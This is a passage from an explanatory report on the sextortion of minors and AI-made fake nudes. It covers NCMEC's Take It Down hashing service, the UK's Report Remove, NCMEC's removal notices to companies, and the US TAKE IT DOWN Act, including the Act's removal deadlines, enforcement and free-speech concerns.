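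Figures are safer to compare within each source than across the two. In the study, most fakes were photos of somebody else, and in the survey this method was nearly twice as common as AI deepfakes. Both sources therefore suggest that the cruder method was still more common than AI, at least until autumn 2024.

NCMEC's 2026 publications do not provide a more recent figure. Its annual report for 2025 counts financial sextortion and generative AI separately and gives no number for cases involving both. According to the report, many sextortion cases still start with a fake account and a boy who sends a picture. When NCMEC released new sextortion data in June 2026, its discussion of offenders' changing methods described a faster move to private and encrypted apps but did not mention AI. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves said the images were fake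 or manipulated, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, though that figure is not limited to cases involving blackmail or AI.

NCMEC is probably right that AI-based blackmail is increasing, since the tools are now so easy to get. But there is no good evidence that it has overtaken blackmail with real pictures, and it might not, because a boy who has sent a real picture knows it is genuine and the blackmailer also has the conversation. Some offenders in the study told boys they would go to prison for sending the image, a threat that makes no sense if the boy sent nothing. NCMEC could settle the question by coding a sample of its 2025 and 2026 reports in the same way as the earlier ones, with a separate category for AI images.

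### Advice to victims

NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay or do anything else the blackmailer wants, because cooperating or paying "rarely stops blackmail". Thorn says more directly that it is generally best not to pay.

The evidence that paying leads to further demands is reasonable, though less exact than the advice suggests. In the 2024 study, 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands. A Canadian study of posts on a Reddit forum for sextortion victims found further demands in 93% of the posts that discussed payment. The 27% figure is probably too low, because a boy may report the crime before the next demand arrives, and the Reddit figure is probably too high, because people whose blackmailer has stopped contacting them have less reason to ask a forum for help. Neither study compared victims who paid with similar victims who refused.

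Blackmailers don't always carry out their threats. In 1,837 reports, the offender named a platform where he would post the image, and 102 of those reports confirmed that he had shared it. More victims may have learned after reporting that their images had been shared. Offenders who did share images often sent them privately to a few people, despite threatening that they would go viral.

Thorn advises victims to report the blackmail to the platform and NCMEC and to block the offender. The FBI asks them to keep usernames, messages and any images for investigators, so it makes sense to save these before blocking the offender. Children and parents in the United States can call NCMEC at 1-800-THE-LOST. NCMEC stresses that the blackmailer is to blame even if the child made a choice they regret.

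All of this applies equally when the image is fake, but children may not realise that. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn that nobody could threaten him because he had never taken such a picture. Warning children not to send nudes would not protect him from a deepfake. Telling children that a leaked picture will ruin their lives can also make things worse for those who have sent one. Blackmailers made that or a similar threat in 38% of the reports with chat logs, and Thorn advises adults not to repeat it.

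## Take It Down, the removal service for images of minors

NCMEC runs Take It Down, a free service that helps people remove nude or sexual images of themselves from the internet if the images show them under 18. People anywhere in the world can use it anonymously. They never have to send anyone the picture, which protects their privacy but makes the service less useful against AI-made images than against real ones.

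### How it works

According to NCMEC's *Take It Down*, the service's home page, the user selects an image or video on their phone or computer, and the website computes a hash on the device, a code from which nobody can rebuild the picture. Only the hash goes to NCMEC, which adds it to a list for companies that have agreed to take part. Those companies can then look for matching files on the public or unencrypted parts of their services.

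Meta says in *Online child protection* that it checks matching content against its policies before acting, so a match does not lead to automatic removal. Some check is necessary because nobody at NCMEC has seen the picture, and a prankster could submit the hash of a harmless photo. NCMEC has a separate hash list for CSAM, and its staff review each image at least three times before adding the hash. NCMEC says 78 companies were using that list at the end of 2025.

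Because users are anonymous, NCMEC cannot tell them whether a platform has found their picture. It warns that platforms may have limited ability to remove older posts. Users should not post the picture themselves after submitting it, since a match could get their own account blocked.

### Which altered copies still match

The two main kinds of hash are cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies only exact copies. Re-saving a photo at slightly lower quality changes the file, so the new hash looks nothing like the old one. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, depends on how the picture looks. Similar pictures get similar hashes, as Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains, so a platform can treat two pictures as a match if their hashes are close enough.

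Take It Down's home page says that its hashes identify an "exact copy", which suggests that they are cryptographic. But when the service launched, CBS News' *Meta cracks down on a growing crime against teenagers* reported that a photo turned sepia or black and white would still match, which requires a perceptual hash. StopNCII is a similar service for adults that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL. Its *FAQ* says that it uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for photos and MD5 for videos. Take It Down was modelled on StopNCII and may well use the same types of hash. If so, a re-saved photo would usually still match, but a re-saved video would not.

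Cropping is a problem for both kinds. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) found that PhotoDNA handles lossy compression well, which happens when someone re-saves a photo as a smaller file, but has limited ability to recognise cropped pictures. CBS News reported that adding an emoji can also defeat the matching. Meta therefore advises teenagers to hash every edited version they have.

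The Internet Watch Foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove* reports that analysts regularly see collages in which blackmailers have combined a boy's nude picture with his face, his contact list and accusations written over the top. A hash of the original picture would probably not match such a collage.

### Meta's funding and the other platforms

NCMEC started the service at the end of December 2022 and had received more than 200 cases by the time of the public announcement on 27 February 2023. The first participants were Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, the social app Yubo and Pornhub's owner, then called MindGeek. CBS News called the project "fully funded" by Meta, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by Courthouse News, said Meta had funded it in part. NCMEC (2023) said that Meta had provided initial funding to build the infrastructure, which is consistent with either account,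 but did not say who pays the running costs.

Meta also built the service into Facebook and Instagram, where users see it when they report a post (Davis, 2023, *New Updates to Help Prevent the Spread of Young People’s Intimate Images*). Snapchat later joined. An undated local news story, News On 6's *'Take It Down' Helps Teens Get Their Sexually Explicit Pictures And Videos*, reports that ten companies participate. That leaves out most of the internet, and a hash only works on sites that check the list. In an August 2024 letter published by Senator Shaheen's office (2024), a group of US senators complained that "too many companies" were not taking part and asked companies whether they would join and, if not, why.

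### How many people use it

Use of Take It Down has grown quickly. NCMEC had received more than 227,000 hashes by November 2024, almost two years after the service began, according to *National nonprofit continues helping teens scrub deepfakes or nonconsensual explicit images* (Garcia, 2024). In 2025 alone, NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

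NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* says that each submission represents a young person. NCMEC can't know that, because the service is anonymous and the same child may submit several times. The report also describes the 273,000 as "hashes created", which is more accurate. Neither the impact report nor the annual CyberTipline report says how many pictures platforms removed or how many were AI-made.

NCMEC cannot tell from a hash whether a picture is fake, and only the platforms know how many matches they found. But NCMEC could ask users whether they think the picture is fake, and it could ask platforms to report their removals in return for access to the hash list. Without the removal figures, it is impossible to say how well Take It Down works.

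### What the British service counts

The UK has a similar service called Report Remove, which the IWF launched with the counselling service Childline in June 2021. Children can submit a web address as well as a file. IWF analysts look at the picture. If it is illegal, they share its hash with companies and ask the site to remove it. The child can get updates by email through a Childline account. Report Remove is less private than Take It Down, but the IWF knows what it has received. In 2025 it received 1,894 reports and confirmed criminal images or videos in 1,175 of them.

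Since 2025, Report Remove has let children say whether they believe a picture is fake. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), they did so in 397 reports in 2025 and in 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts found illegal material in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

The monthly rate has therefore roughly doubled, but the number of children who are victims of AI fakes may not have. The IWF has promoted the service through police and schools, and total reports rose 66% in 2025. The 2025 figure is also too low if the IWF added the question partway through that year. The analysts confirmed that the pictures were illegal, but the children were the ones who identified them as fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. These figures on fakes are still better than any NCMEC has published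 about Take It Down.

### Three hard cases

If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and shows it to people on his phone, the girl has no file to hash unless somebody has sent her a copy. NCMEC tells users never to download a picture to submit it, since possessing it may be a crime. It also tells them to use the device on which the picture was taken, which doesn't apply to a fake. If she has no copy, NCMEC advises reporting to the CyberTipline or phoning for help.

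Even if the police seized the boy's phone, NCMEC might not be able to share the hash. One reason, its chief legal officer told a House subcommittee, is that the law lets NCMEC build its shared CSAM list only from files in CyberTipline reports (Souras, 2025, *Testimony of Yiota Souras*). The list could therefore cover only 3,900 of the more than 32,000 child victims police had identified.

If the boy sends the picture to a group chat with end-to-end encryption, the company running the chat cannot compare it with Take It Down's list, because only the people in the chat can read the messages. Take It Down's coverage has shrunk since its launch for this reason. It initially covered unencrypted messages on Facebook Messenger, but Meta made encryption the default there between December 2023 and the summer of 2024.

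NCMEC has openly criticized this change, although Meta helped pay for Take It Down. Souras told Congress that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents to the CyberTipline in 2024 than in 2023, after adjusting for changes in how it files reports. She called encryption the most likely cause. The timing fits her explanation, but Google, X, Discord and Microsoft also sent at least 20% fewer reports that year, and NCMEC could not explain why.

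NCMEC says it supports encryption because it protects privacy, but wants safeguards for children. One option is for an app to check pictures on the user's phone before encrypting them. Apple planned to check users' devices and iCloud photos for known abuse images, but dropped the idea in 2022 after a backlash. It told Wired that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data".

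Take It Down's hashes would be especially awkward to use this way. Nobody has reviewed them, so someone at the company has to look at each match, and the app would have to send that person a picture from a private chat. NCMEC's CSAM list would cause fewer false alarms, but using it would still require software that inspects private messages.

If a platform removes the fake and the boy makes another from the same photo, even a perceptual hash of the first fake is unlikely to match the new one, because the pose or body will be different. Hashing the original photo wouldn't help either, because the girl is clothed in it and it looks too different. Only AI tools that look for new images have much chance of catching the new fake. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* describes how platforms combine these tools with hash matching for known images.

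Take It Down works best for a child who took a real picture, still has it and fears that somebody will post it on a large public platform. That describes many blackmail victims but not most victims of nudify apps, who may never have a copy of the fake image.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a federal law with almost the same name as NCMEC's service, but it works differently. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its ban on knowingly publishing intimate images of adults or children without consent took effect immediately. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the law also requires platforms to remove such images, real or AI-made, on request, and that this requirement took effect a year later.

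Platforms must give victims a way to request removal. They must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). A victim can point to a post without having the file, which solves part of the problem with Take It Down, but an edited copy may need another request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the law, has advised companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review.

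The FTC began enforcement on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaint website, also called TakeItDown. The site takes complaints about platforms that ignored a valid removal request or have no process for making one. That month the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The FTC complained that these companies seemed to have no way for victims to request removal of images on their sites. It did not object to the tools themselves, so a company could presumably answer the letter by adding a request form and keep selling fake nudes. The FTC also said that the letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, advises victims on what to do when the 48 hours have passed. The FTC does not seem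 to have sued anyone under the Act so far.

### Could platforms remove too much?

The main free-speech objection is to the removal duty. A platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a large fine, while the Act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious company may remove whatever people complain about, and small platforms with few moderators have the most reason to do so. People could exploit this to suppress a news photo, satire or a lawful picture of a consenting adult.

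Supporters answer that voluntary action has failed and that victims cannot wait. Souras said that a primary goal for survivors is to get the images offline, and that financial penalties give companies a reason to remove them. Some of the companies the Act would affect also supported it. X and Adobe signed a letter to House leaders that NCMEC had organised, according to MLex's *X and Adobe join effort to pass Take It Down Act* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* includes TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. This support suggests that large companies thought they could accept the deadline, but it is little evidence of how the Act would affect users whose lawful posts might be removed.

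The objection is much weaker for images of minors, because there is rarely a good reason to publish a nude of a real child. But the same process covers adults, and a false request can target any picture. The seriousness of the problem depends on how often platforms remove lawful material, which they would have to disclose. Souras asked Congress to require annual transparency reports from platforms on how they handle child exploitation. If those reports also counted refused and mistaken removal requests under the Act, both sides could check their claims.

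NCMEC has supported the Act since its introduction in June 2024, mainly because it covers nude images that don't qualify as CSAM. Souras testified in March 2025 that NCMEC knew of at least 37 cases involving nudify apps in American schools and believed many more had gone unreported.

Souras also argued that the law would help police intervene earlier in blackmail. She described a platform's report that an apparent 15-year-old had uploaded a nude picture. Twelve days later, the platform reported that an adult was demanding gift cards from the child. The case shows why police might want to follow up on such images, but it is weak evidence for the Act. The first report contained nothing about the blackmailer or how the picture had been shared, and a new crime of publishing would not have supplied that information.

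### NCMEC's notices to companies

NCMEC also asks companies directly to remove images. Its staff review reported material and notify the platform hosting it if they find CSAM, other exploitative images of an identified child, or predatory text about one. Other exploitative images include nudes that don't meet the legal definition of CSAM. Staff keep sending notices until the company deals with the material. In 2025 they sent more than 172,000 notices, and the average time to removal was 2.6 days.

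| Way to get an image removed | What the victim needs | Who looks at the image | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down | A copy already on their device | The platform, after a match | No deadline |
| NCMEC's notices | A report that leads staff to the image | NCMEC's staff, then the platform | 2.6 days on average in 2025 |
| Request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | A valid request to the platform | The platform | 48 hours by law |

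The 2.6-day average is about 14 hours longer than the Act's 48-hour limit, but the two are hard to compare because most companies might respond within hours while a few take weeks. The average also doesn't cover images that companies refuse to remove, which NCMEC lists separately. The 2025 figure predates the Act's removal duty, so the 2026 figure will give a first indication of whether the threat of fines has made companies faster.
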